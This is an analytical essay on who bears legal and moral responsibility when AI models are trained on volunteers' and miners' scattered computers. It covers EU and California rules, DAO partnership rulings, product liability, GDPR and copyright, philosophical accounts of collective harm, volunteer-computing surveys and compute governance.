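In a hypothetical case, someone posts training software and a starting model on a forum under a false name and never returns. Thousands of people join, and their devices merge the updates among themselves, each keeping a full copy of the model. After two years, the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP. No recorded run has worked like this at anything near that scale.

The EU's rules do not make clear who would have to notify the Commission. The person who posted the starting model may, in a loose sense, have had the finished model developed, but did not release it and may be impossible to find. The author of the software supplied a tool. A participant helped train the model but may not know how large the run has become.

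The Commission suggests that a collaboration might itself be the provider. That could apply here, because the Act's definition includes any "other body". A group that voted on what to train and kept a shared fund might be such a body, but people who have only installed the same program probably aren't. Even if they were, the guidelines do not explain which of them would have to sign the notification, pay for the tests or write the documentation.

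A participant who uploaded the finished model under her own name would be easier to identify. She helped to develop the model and was the first to supply it, so she could fit the definition of a provider if she did this as part of a business. That would be harsh if she had done only a tiny share of the training. If she uploaded it as a hobby, she might not be acting "in the course of a commercial activity", and the model could circulate in Europe without a provider.

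The AI Office would then probably look for a company that used the model. If a firm in Berlin built a chatbot on it, the firm could test the chatbot and would have any duties that the Act imposes for AI systems of that kind, but it would not have developed the underlying model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company in this position becomes the model's provider if the original developer clearly excluded use in the EU. The guidelines do not cover an original developer whom nobody can identify. Treating the firm as the provider would be sensible, because otherwise it could avoid the rules by choosing a model with no known origin. However, this treatment would stretch the Act's wording.

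In California, nobody would have a duty until the run passed 10²⁶ operations. The person who posted the starting model could then be a frontier developer for having "initiated the training". It is uncertain whether this would apply to somebody who had expected only a few hundred volunteers. An ordinary participant would have done some of the training, but it would be strange to say that she had trained a frontier model with one gaming card. If a court treated everyone who joined as a single developer, the group would have to publish safety information and report incidents. It would probably have no revenue of its own, which would exempt it from the heaviest duties, but some member would still have to do the publishing and reporting.

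## Liability under general law

The EU can fine a model's provider under the AI Act, but the fine would not go to the pensioner who lost her savings to a scam. To get her money back, she would have to sue somebody under more general laws. The scammer may be impossible to find, so her lawyer would look for people who had helped to make the model. Courts and legislators made the relevant rules for other things, such as cryptocurrency and faulty goods, so one can only infer how they would apply to a training run.

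If a company had organised the run, as Pluralis and Covenant organised theirs, a claimant would first pursue the company. If no company had, the claimant would need to show that the participants formed a group that the law holds liable.

### When a group becomes a partnership

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether or not they meant to. Two friends who start selling sandwiches together are partners even if they have never signed anything. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California set out the rule in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). Courts consider whether the people involved had a right to help manage the business, shared its profits and losses, and contributed money, property or services. Sharing profits is only evidence of a partnership, but some role in management is almost essential.

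Each partner is normally liable for everything the partnership owes. If five partners owed the pensioner $20,000, she could collect all of it from the richest, who would then have to recover the others' shares. People usually avoid this risk by registering a company.

### Three rulings on token holders

The *Sarcuni* case concerned bZx, software for lending cryptocurrency and betting on its price with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members decide by voting with digital tokens. One founder, Kyle Kistner, said that if regulators asked the founders to comply, they could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community". In November 2021, a hacker emailed a developer an infected Word document, obtained his private key and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. Nineteen users, who had lost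 $1.7 million between them, sued for negligence.

The court let the claim proceed against Kistner and two investment firms. On the facts the users alleged, every token holder was a partner, because holders could propose and vote on decisions, including whether to pay themselves from the treasury. The court dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, the company that ran the trading platform at the time of the hack, because the users had not alleged that Leveragebox held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared in the DAO's profits.

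The DAO later took the name Ooki, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, sued it for running an illegal trading platform. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the regulator's well-pleaded facts as true and entered a default judgment. The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which counts as a "person" under commodity trading law. *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023) lists a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration.

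The CFTC had described the association as holders who "have voted those tokens", according to Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023). That description excluded anyone who had bought tokens but never voted. Ooki DAO was the only defendant, so the judge did not decide whether any individual member had to pay.

A year later, the same court considered a much larger organisation, Lido, which pools people's cryptocurrency, uses it to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and keeps part of the reward. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on about 132 Lido tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the DAO should have registered the tokens as securities. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Lido was only software. According to the complaint,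 Lido had a treasury, held votes and had hired more than 70 employees.

Judge Vince Chhabria accepted a narrower theory of partnership than the *Sarcuni* court had. Holding a token did not automatically make someone a partner, because not every holder could take a meaningful part in running the business. On the facts alleged, three of the firms could take such a part. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens and guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to join in governance, and Dragonfly had used its votes to approve the sale of more tokens to itself. The claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, failed because Samuels had alleged little more than that it had bought tokens and that Lido valued its expertise.

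The line between partners and other holders is still unclear. The law professor Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts that a court could easily separate the big investors from everyone else with a vote. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its paper *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), objects that an investor may now face trial merely for intending to take an active role. Judge Chhabria said that later evidence might show that the partnership included only the founders, or that it included every holder.

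None of the three rulings made an individual token holder pay anything. In *Sarcuni* and *Samuels*, the defendants asked for dismissal before either side produced evidence, and each judge decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. The Lido case was still going in September 2025, when the court held that months of litigation had ended any right to move the dispute to private arbitration, according to Duane Morris' *Key Crypto Class Action Trends, Rulings* (2025).

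### Does lending a computer make someone a partner?

The sahajBERT volunteers probably weren't partners, because they weren't running a business for profit. They might have been an unincorporated association, which can have any lawful purpose. But California law does not make members of a nonprofit association liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

A contributor to Pluralis-8B supplied something to a business, but she had no vote and received points instead of a share of the profits. The court dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, even though it ran an entire trading platform and was more closely involved in bZx than she was in Pluralis. By analogy, she would not be a partner even under the broad test in *Sarcuni*. There is even less reason to treat the architecture firm whose workstation joined without its permission as a partner, because it never agreed to work with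 anyone.

Covenant's miners earned tokens, so they are more exposed to liability as partners. They could argue that the tokens were pay for work, which California law distinguishes from a partner's share of the profits. The tokens also gave them no vote on what Covenant trained, whereas bZx's tokens made their holders partners because they carried votes. This defence would weaken if Bittensor let token holders take over a subnet, because a miner who had saved enough tokens to choose the next model would look much more like Dragonfly.

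A network that shared revenue with contributors and let them vote on its models would resemble the DAOs most closely. Pluralis's researchers have proposed revenue sharing for models that nobody can extract. Anyone organising a network with both features should register a company or similar body before admitting contributors. Otherwise, a contributor who had lent one graphics card and voted twice might have to argue in court about whether her participation was "meaningful".

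Even if the pensioner found a partnership to sue, she would still have to show that it had wronged her. California courts don't usually award compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the two sides had a special relationship. In *Sarcuni*, the court found one because bZx's users had deposited money with a service that promised to keep it safe, and three earlier hacks had made the danger foreseeable. Evidence that the training run's organisers had ignored tests showing the model was good at fraud would help the pensioner, but she has never heard of the run and has had no dealings with them.

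Participants would have a stronger claim than the pensioner if the run itself harmed them. Suppose an operator kept its signing key on an ordinary office computer, and a hacker used the key to send malicious software to everyone in the run. The participants would have relied on the operator's security, much as bZx's users relied on the developers'. The operator could not count on a hidden disclaimer. The *Sarcuni* court refused to apply terms of use that users could reach only through a small link at the bottom of the page, below at least eighteen others.

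### People who only write the software

Pluralis's liability for a model that strangers trained with its published code would depend on how the law treats developers whose software other people control. Courts have begun to consider this question in cases about blockchain code.

In the American case *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023), people who had bought scam tokens on a cryptocurrency exchange couldn't identify the scammers, so they sued the exchange's developers and investors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in its Lido ruling that the *Risley* court rejected the claim and compared it to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a fraud by a listed company. The developers had not persuaded anyone to buy the scam tokens.

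English judges were more receptive that year to a claim against Bitcoin developers. Schwinger explains in *Going after blockchain coders* that the claim rested on the developers' alleged authority over the code and their ability to change it. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the developers owed the alleged duty.

The two rulings are compatible if liability depends on continuing control. A developer who can change software that others rely on may owe them a legal duty, while one who has only published a tool is less likely to be liable. Chhabria made a similar distinction in the Lido case, noting that anyone could copy Lido's code but that Samuels was suing the people who operated a particular copy. On this reasoning, Pluralis would be responsible for runs on its own servers, but probably not for a stranger's run on copied code, because it could neither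 change nor stop that run.

The analogy has limits. *Risley* depended on a question of securities law, whether the developers had solicited a sale. In a negligence case over a dangerous model, the court would ask what the developers could have foreseen. The English claimant said it owned bitcoins that the software controlled, whereas the pensioner owns nothing inside a training program. A developer's motives could also matter. The *Sarcuni* court quoted Kistner's remark about having given everything to the community when it rejected the argument that partnership law should not apply. A court might be similarly unsympathetic to somebody who removed the operator's controls from training software to put a run beyond the law's reach.

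### Defective products in the EU

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a person harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive expressly includes software and gives AI systems as an example. Its definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their name on it.

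EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Models already on the market, such as Covenant-72B, therefore remain under the older rules. A later version could count as a new product if someone changed its purpose and made it riskier.

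The pensioner could not use the directive to recover her savings, because it does not compensate people who have lost only money. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. If the scam had made her ill, she could claim for the illness, but she would still have to show that the model was defective, and a model that writes a persuasive email when asked is working as its makers intended.

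The directive would be more useful to a man who took ten times the right dose of his medicine after asking a health chatbot about it. Suppose a firm in Berlin had built the chatbot on a volunteer-trained model. He could sue the firm even if the fault lay in the model, without working out which of several hundred participants had caused it. If technical complexity made the defect or its cause too hard to prove, the court could accept that it was likely instead of requiring full proof. If a saboteur had exploited a weakness in the model, the firm could not reduce what it owed him by blaming the saboteur.

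The volunteers would probably not be liable. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and its preamble says that contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market. When a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable and the original developers are not. If the rule had applied when the researchers released sahajBERT, it would probably have protected them as well as the volunteers, provided a court treated openly released weights as open-source software.

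The directive covers products that companies give away in the course of a commercial activity, so an open licence alone would not exempt a company like Covenant. If Covenant released a defective model next year, the injured man might be able to sue both it and the Berlin firm for the full amount. A disclaimer like the one in the MIT licence would not protect either company from his claim.

It is less certain that a file of weights is a product. The directive excludes information, including e-books and "the mere source code of software", and weights do nothing until a program runs them. But a working chatbot is clearly software, and a court would probably treat the weights inside it as a component. A miner's update also goes into the product, but it seems far-fetched to treat a paid miner as a component maker. Twenty minutes of calculation on somebody else's model is more like a service, and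 the directive does not generally cover services.

Participants could also be the injured parties. If a company's training program wiped the family photographs from a contributor's home computer, she could claim the cost of recovering them, as well as for any damage to the computer, even if she sometimes used it for work. The architecture firm would have to rely on contract or negligence, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property that people use purely for work.

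If nobody is liable, or the liable parties cannot pay, the directive allows EU countries to compensate victims from public or private funds, but does not require them to set up a scheme to do so. Such compensation could matter after a training run that had no operator.

### Personal data in the training text

Text from the web contains names, addresses and gossip about real people. The product directive does not change the EU's data-protection law, so someone whose details ended up in a model could still seek compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A participant's liability under the GDPR and copyright law depends partly on what data her device receives.

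| Run | Who chose the text | Training text on participants' devices | Complete weights on participants' devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | Researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant, though miners could add more | Yes | Yes |
| Teutonic | Each miner | Yes | Yes |
| INTELLECT-2, trace writers | Prime Intellect set the problems | Only the problems and the model's answers | Yes |
| Pluralis-8B, outside contributors | Pluralis | No, only intermediate results | No |

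The GDPR assigns most duties to the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer to a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. In most recorded runs, the operator chose the text and the purpose, so it would be the controller if the GDPR applied to it. A Covenant miner who trained only on assigned text looks like a processor, but one who added a collection of private emails would be a controller for those emails. A Teutonic miner who picked all of the text would be a controller for all of the personal data in it.

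The GDPR requires a contract between a controller and each processor, setting out what the processor may do and how it must protect the data. The joining documents that Pluralis, Psyche and CrowdGPT published contain no such terms. A run based in Europe that sent personal data to hundreds of homes without these contracts would probably violate the regulation, however careful the participants were.

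The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, and volunteers might argue that their participation is a hobby covered by this exemption. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected a similar argument in 2018, in a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses made on people they visited. It also held that the religious community could be a controller jointly with its members because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it never saw the notes. By analogy, a sponsor who recruits volunteers and coordinates their work could be a controller without handling the training text.

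A host who is not the participant is probably neither a controller nor a processor. The architecture firm did not decide to process the text and was not processing it on anyone else's behalf. That could change on Monday, when the firm discovers the program. If it then knowingly let the training continue, it would find it harder to argue that it had no part in the processing.

Pluralis's outside contributors have a further defence, because their machines received lists of numbers rather than sentences. Those numbers would not be personal data if nobody could reasonably recover information about a person from them. Participants with complete weights are more exposed, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and storing personal data counts as processing it. If someone asked for their address to be removed from a model like sahajBERT, the operator could correct its own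 copy but not the copies on 40 volunteers' computers.

Under the GDPR, a controller is liable for damage from unlawful processing unless it can prove that it was not responsible in any way. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. A miner who followed Covenant's instructions and kept the data secure would therefore face little risk from a compensation claim, but one who later published the text would face a high risk.

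### Copies of books on a home computer

Copyright law is stricter with people who simply follow instructions. Copying a protected work without permission is an infringement unless an exception applies, and in the United States the copier's good faith is no defence, though it can reduce what she has to pay. For a registered work, a court can usually award between $750 and $30,000 without proof of loss, and as little as $200 if she had no reason to know that the copy was unlawful.

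A Covenant-72B miner trained on 11.8 million tokens in each round, which is about the length of a hundred novels at three-quarters of a word per token. If any of that text were in copyright, the miner's machine would have held a copy of it. The miner could argue that Covenant made the copy, because Covenant chose the text and wrote the program that downloaded it. American courts often ask whose actions caused the copying, but a miner who deliberately started the program can't be sure that a judge wouldn't decide that hers did. An employee who set up training on her firm's workstation would be in the same position, and the firm would have a stronger argument than she would that it hadn't copied anything.

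The main American defence to a copyright claim is fair use, which depends on facts such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access for data mining, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. The operator is much better placed than a participant to know the facts relevant to both defences, such as where the text came from and whether its publishers had objected. A participant who receives a shard of text with no list of sources has no practical way to check them.

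A publisher would normally prefer to sue the operator, which chose the text and is more likely to have money. Participants could still be sued, however. Record companies sued thousands of individual file-sharers in the 2000s, partly to discourage others. In a run without an operator, the participants might be the only people a publisher could find.

Pluralis's outside contributors avoid much of this problem, since their machines never held the text. In a data-parallel run, a participant who deleted the text after training would no longer be storing it but would still have copied it, and the complete weights might still contain memorised passages. It is unsettled whether weights that can reproduce a passage count as a copy of it. An operator could spare participants most of the financial risk by publishing its list of sources before they join and promising to pay their legal costs if a copyright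 owner sues.

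## What a single contributor is morally answerable for

A contributor who owes nothing in law may still have done something wrong, or may owe the victims something that no court would order.

Suppose 330 people, including a nurse with a gaming PC, each lend one computer to a 40-day training run, and every computer does an equal share of the work. Fraudsters later use the finished model to write messages that cheat 1,000 pensioners out of $3,300 each. If the nurse had not taken part, the other computers would have done her share and produced almost the same model. It is hard to see what she or any other contributor did wrong, even though together they made the model.

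When many people contribute to a result, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Thompson (1980) described it among government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, but Thompson thinks both answers distort what responsibility means. He would ask of each person whether she helped to cause the result and whether she acted willingly.

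Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning. Training on borrowed computers worsens the problem of many hands, because even the processing power comes from strangers.

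### If the run would have finished anyway

The nurse's simplest defence is that the pensioners would have lost just as much money without her, so she had no reason to stay out of the run. The philosopher Julia Nefsky explains in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this argument is troubling because everyone in the group can use it. It would excuse all 330 contributors even if the sponsor had told them that the model was for fraud. The sponsor could not use it, because there would have been no run without the sponsor.

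One could instead give each contributor an equal share of the harm. The nurse would then answer for $10,000, or about three pensioners' losses. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) rejects this method. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. With equal shares, each rescuer would get credit for five lives, so the fifth would seem right to join the others instead of saving a stranger who will otherwise die, even though joining them saves nobody. Similarly, the nurse's share doesn't mean that the pensioners would have lost $10,000 less if she had stayed out.

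In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped much of this debate, Derek Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This fits the intuition that 330 people who knowingly build a tool for fraud have all done wrong.

But someone has to decide which acts belong to the set. The nurse could reply that 329 computers were enough, so hers was not part of what caused the harm. Parfit proposed further rules for membership, but Nefsky notes that he later admitted they left out the acts he wanted to include. The limits of the set are also unclear, since the electricity company contributed to the run too.

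### A small chance of making a large difference

Kagan defends consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. He thinks the nurse's defence leaves out what she could have expected before she joined. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders. But a customer who doesn't know how many others will buy a chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group of exactly the right size to trigger an order, and then 25 more chickens will suffer. So on average, each purchase causes one chicken to suffer.

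A training run could work the same way. Suppose it needs 250 computers to finish before the sponsor's money runs out. If exactly 250 people join, any one of them could prevent the fraud by staying away, but if 330 join, no one person can. The nurse doesn't know in advance how many will join. If she thinks every total from 1 to 330 is equally likely, she has a 1 in 330 chance of being essential to a model that will do $3.3 million of damage, which is an expected loss of $10,000. This happens to equal her share of the harm, but it measures the risk she took when she joined.

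She should also count the good the model might do. If she expected the model to be a general-purpose assistant that would help far more people than it harmed, the benefits could outweigh the expected loss, and Kagan would have no objection to her joining. A run meant only for fraud would have no such benefits.

Kagan accepts that his argument doesn't apply when a customer knows her purchase won't trigger an order. If a reliable caller tells her that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, she knows hers will be the 67th and won't trigger one. A consequentialist then can't object to her buying it unless doing so encourages other people to do the same.

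Someone who had queued for hours to join Pluralis-8B could be fairly sure that the run would go ahead without her, but a volunteer for CrowdGPT, which had eight contributors, could not. On Kagan's account, people therefore have less reason to stay out of a harmful run as it becomes more popular.

Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls cases like this pre-emption. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another scientist will do equivalent work. George's research could have a large effect on the world, but his taking the job makes no difference, because the same effect would occur without him. Calculating expected results doesn't change this, since somebody is certain to take the job.

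The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) accepts this conclusion when other people are determined to cause the harm whatever happens, because the fault is then theirs and a refusal that changes nothing is pointless. This answer is reasonable if the queue is full of fraudsters, but less convincing if it is full of nurses who each join because they can see the others waiting. The post acknowledges that a moral theory has a problem if everyone follows it correctly and they still cause the harm together.

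Budolfson (2018) argues against replies like Kagan's in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. He points out that, in the case of climate change, if one car journey pushes emissions past a dangerous level, other people's journeys would have done so a moment later anyway.

The delay would be longer in the nurse's run. If nobody replaced her, the run would have 329 computers instead of 330, and 40 days of work would take about three hours more. If the fraudsters used the model steadily for a year, until a bank found a way to block their messages, those three hours would be worth about $1,100 to them. If someone from the queue replaced her within minutes, her absence would cost them almost nothing.

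### Effects too small to notice

If the sponsor had planned to stop on a fixed date, the nurse's absence would have meant slightly less training and perhaps a slightly worse model. Philosophers have long used thought experiments about torture to argue over whether such a tiny effect can matter.

In Kagan's version of a case from Parfit, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that gives a man electric shocks. Each switch raises the current by too little for him to feel, but with all of them on, he is in agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must change how the man feels. If someone asked him at every stage whether he was in pain, he would answer "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so his answer would have to change somewhere.

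Nefsky replies that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing nearly all of them does. As Venkatesh summarises her view, the boundary is vague, and one can't use an unsolved paradox to prove that one particular switch matters. The post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side, arguing that either many of the contributions do a little harm each or a few of them do a lot, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was wrong.

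Fraud is an easier case than pain because a pensioner either sends the money or doesn't. If 1/330 less training had made the messages 0.1% less successful, one of the 1,000 victims would have kept her savings. Nobody could identify her, but her loss would be as real as any other. The nurse can argue that she made no difference only if the other contributors would have made up for her missing work.

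### Joining in as a reason to answer for the result

On Christopher Kutz's account, someone takes part in a collective action if she acts intending to do her part in it, and she can then be accountable for what the group does even if it didn't need her. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz applies this to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. He holds every participant accountable in some form for the firestorm, although each contributed only a small part of it.

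Being accountable in this sense doesn't always mean being at fault. In one of Kutz's examples, two friends are having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but the picnic was hers too, so she may owe the gardener an apology or some help with the cost.

If the nurse knew that the run was meant to produce a tool for fraud, she intentionally helped build it. On Kutz's view, she shares accountability for what happened to the pensioners, even if others were waiting to take her place. She might say that she only wanted the tokens the run paid and didn't care whether anyone used the model. Writers on complicity disagree about whether a helper has to want the crime to succeed or only has to know that she is making it possible. But it would be odd to excuse her, since she knew the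 project was criminal and took money for her part in it.

Suppose the sponsor had told the nurse that the model would help hospitals write letters, while secretly planning to sell it to fraudsters. Kutz requires the members of a group to have broadly the same idea of what they are doing. The nurse and the sponsor did not, so she took no part in the fraud. She still trained a model with 329 other people, and like the friend at the picnic, she may owe the victims some response. But her connection to the harm is weaker than the friend's, because the fraudsters were never part of her group.

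The owner of the architecture firm didn't know that his workstation was training anything, so he had no intention to take part and falls outside Kutz's account. A man who rents out his graphics card online without asking what it will do also falls outside it. The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren would include him, because they think a person takes part simply by adding to whatever causes the harm, in this case training, if enough other people add to it as well.

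In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023), Nefsky doubts that participation alone can make an act wrong and describes two difficulties with Kutz's view. First, if a contribution is useless to a project, it is unclear why making it should count as doing one's part. Second, Kutz sometimes suggests that an act can also count because of what it expresses, but other acts could express the same thing. If the nurse's only reason for leaving the run was to show sympathy for the pensioners, she could post a message of support and keep her computer in the run.

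Nefsky's own answer in *The Morality of Collective Harm* is that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. This describes the nurse's position well, because her computer did 1/330 of the work even if another could have done it. But Nefsky is mainly asking what reason people have to act before the harm occurs, while Kutz is asking what they owe afterwards. One could therefore accept her criticism and still think the nurse owes the pensioners something.

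The table applies each position to three people: a nurse who knew the model was for fraud, a nurse whom the sponsor misled, and the sponsor who planned the fraud. It assumes that the misled nurse had no reasonable way to discover the truth.

| Position | Nurse who knew | Nurse whom the sponsor misled | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-difference argument | Did nothing wrong, if the run didn't need her | Did nothing wrong | Did wrong, because there would have been no run otherwise |
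| Parfit, on combined effects | Did wrong, if her act belongs to the harmful set | Her act belongs to the same set, but ignorance excuses her | Did wrong |
| Kagan, on expected effects | Did wrong, unless she knew that the run had computers to spare | Had no reason to expect harm | Did wrong |
| Kutz, on participation | Shares accountability for the fraud | Took no part in the fraud, but may owe the victims some response | Accountable and at fault |
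| Nefsky, on helping | Had a reason to stay out, because her work helped | Had the same reason but couldn't have known it | Had a much stronger reason not to start the run |

The sponsor is to blame on every position. The positions differ most on the nurse who knew, and there Kutz's is more convincing. Joining a fraud does not seem acceptable just because many others are willing to take part.

### What volunteers know and why they join

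Most real contributors probably fall between the nurse who knew and the nurse the sponsor misled. Researchers have surveyed people who lend computers to scientific projects about why they joined, and the answers give some idea of how much a project's purpose matters to them.

For SETI@home, Nov, Arazy and Anderson compared volunteers' survey answers with records of how much computing they had done. This is a useful check on self-reports, although Anderson also directed the project. Viola Krebs's study of MalariaControl.net, a project that simulates how malaria spreads, appeared in *First Monday*, volume 15, number 2 (2010). The table also includes surveys of World Community Grid and Folding@home volunteers.

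| Project | People who answered | Questions | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 274, chosen at random | Motives, for comparison with activity logs | Enjoyment and reputation mattered but did not predict how much people contributed; team members contributed more |
| MalariaControl.net | 693 to 1,097, depending on the question | Which of ten possible motives mattered | Contributing to a community and helping a cause came first; professional experience, networking and learning mattered less |
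| World Community Grid | 15,627 | Motives and background | Almost 70% wanted to support health research; 58% wanted to use spare computing power |
| Folding@home | 407 | 28 questions on motives, background and involvement | The most common reason, which 25% gave, was to make a contribution; 18% mentioned experience of a disease such as cancer or Alzheimer's |

Oded Nov, who led the SETI@home research, says in NYU's *What Motivates Volunteer Computing Contributors?* that these volunteers care a lot about the particular science a project supports. Some also care about what happens to the results. In the World Community Grid forum thread *What motivates you to participate and who have you recruited?*, a volunteer from Greece writes that a big factor for him was that the project would publish its results instead of selling them.

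A sponsor who lies about a run's purpose or about who will get the model is therefore deceiving volunteers about something many of them joined for, which is a good reason to move blame from the volunteers to the sponsor. But volunteers can care about a purpose without checking it, and the surveys provide little evidence of whether they had looked into a project's claims or thought about misuse. One Folding@home volunteer told an interviewer that he at first thought the program was a way to test his hardware and learned only later that it was doing science.

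The surveys may also overstate how much the average volunteer knows, because keen people are more likely to answer. In the Folding@home survey, 79% of respondents took part in online forums about the project. Between a third and two-fifths of respondents in the World Community Grid and Folding@home surveys worked in information technology. A nurse who installed a program on a friend's recommendation might know much less.

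None of these surveys covers people who lend computers to AI training, and no comparable survey of them seems to exist. Their motives could be quite different. Covenant's miners earned tokens and used expensive data-centre processors, so wanting to support health research or use spare computing power probably had little to do with why they joined. A survey of AI contributors could ask who they think will receive the weights, whether they own the computers they lend, and what would make them leave.

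### Asking, leaving and speaking up

The nurse can do more about the next run than about the last one. Before joining, she could ask the operator what the model is for and how it will be tested and released, and choose another project if the operator won't answer. Someone who recruits other people has more reason to ask. The volunteer from Greece had brought almost 25 people into World Community Grid. In a run of 330 computers, he and 25 recruits with one computer each would account for nearly 8% of the machines.

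A contributor who discovers during the run that the sponsor has lied should normally leave. Leaving is usually easy, and volunteers often do it. By April 2010, nearly five out of six people who had registered for BOINC projects no longer took part, according to *Retaining volunteers in VCPs* (2010).

Her departure alone would do little to stop the run, so she should also warn the other contributors. If 100 of the 330 left halfway through and nobody replaced them, the remaining 20 days of work would take nearly 29. A public warning might also deter people in the queue from joining. Venkatesh suggests that pre-emption may need a political and collective solution, and a warning like this is a modest example because it gives people who are individually replaceable a chance to act together.

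After the fraud, the nurse could delete her copy of the weights and give investigators any records that would help them. Demanding $10,000 from her would be unreasonable if she had joined in good faith. If she had known about the fraud and earned tokens from it, she should at least give up those earnings.

One might object that even these duties are too much to expect of somebody doing a favour. The nurse can't read billions of words of training text or judge whether a safety test is any good. If the questions take her whole weekend, she may decide not to volunteer, and useful projects would lose people like her.

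This objection is a good reason not to make volunteers investigate a run, but they can still reasonably be expected to read a clear description of it. If each of the 330 contributors spent two hours looking for the same facts, they would spend 660 hours in total. The sponsor already knows most of these facts and could publish them on one page. The sponsor's duty to explain the run should therefore come before a volunteer's duty to ask about it. A volunteer has usually done enough by reading the page and believing it, if it looks honest.

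A contributor's duties should depend partly on her wider habits. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms Lavish, who drives a large car for fun most Sundays and flies constantly, with Ms Green, who very occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If each takes a drive that produces the same emissions, the expected harm is the same, so judging one drive at a time could mean condemning both women or neither. Nefsky thinks people instead have an imperfect duty to do enough overall, with some choice about when and how.

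The same approach would suit people who lend computers. A miner who puts forty graphics cards into whichever run pays best, and never asks what the runs are for, falls well short of such a duty. A nurse who usually reads the project page but forgot one weekend does not fall well short of it, even if her PC did as much work that weekend as one of the miner's cards.

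## Proposals for governing computing power spread across homes

Volunteers can't reasonably be expected to do more than read a project's page and judge whether it seems honest, but that won't stop a sponsor who lies. People who want governments to prevent dangerous training runs have therefore looked for others with more power to intervene, and most started with the companies that own data centres.

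### Why compute governance began with data centres

Compute governance means using control over computing power to influence how people develop and use AI. An article in Lawfare lists three aims: seeing who builds and uses large models, steering computing power towards better purposes, and enforcing rules.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Large AI sites are detectable, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Access is excludable, because whoever has a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips are quantifiable, so a regulator can count them and look up their speed. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments have few factories to watch.

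When training moves into homes, the hardware still comes from a few suppliers, but computing power becomes harder to detect, restrict and measure. A gaming PC needs no planning permission or special power line. Its owner can control who uses that machine but not who joins the training run. A regulator could in principle still count graphics cards, but the total compute depends on how much work they do together, and normally only the run's operator knows that.

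In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it technically infeasible to train on huge numbers of scattered gaming cards, but they saw no fundamental obstacle. If it became possible, they wrote, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance. Gaming cards have since done a substantial part of the training run for Pluralis-8B, although the run was small and a company was in charge.

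### What a cloud company does that a household doesn't

Most AI developers rent their computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the companies renting it out should have legal duties of their own, including protecting AI systems and keeping records. It also examines whether these companies could verify customers' identities, distinguish AI training from other work and add up the computing power each customer uses.

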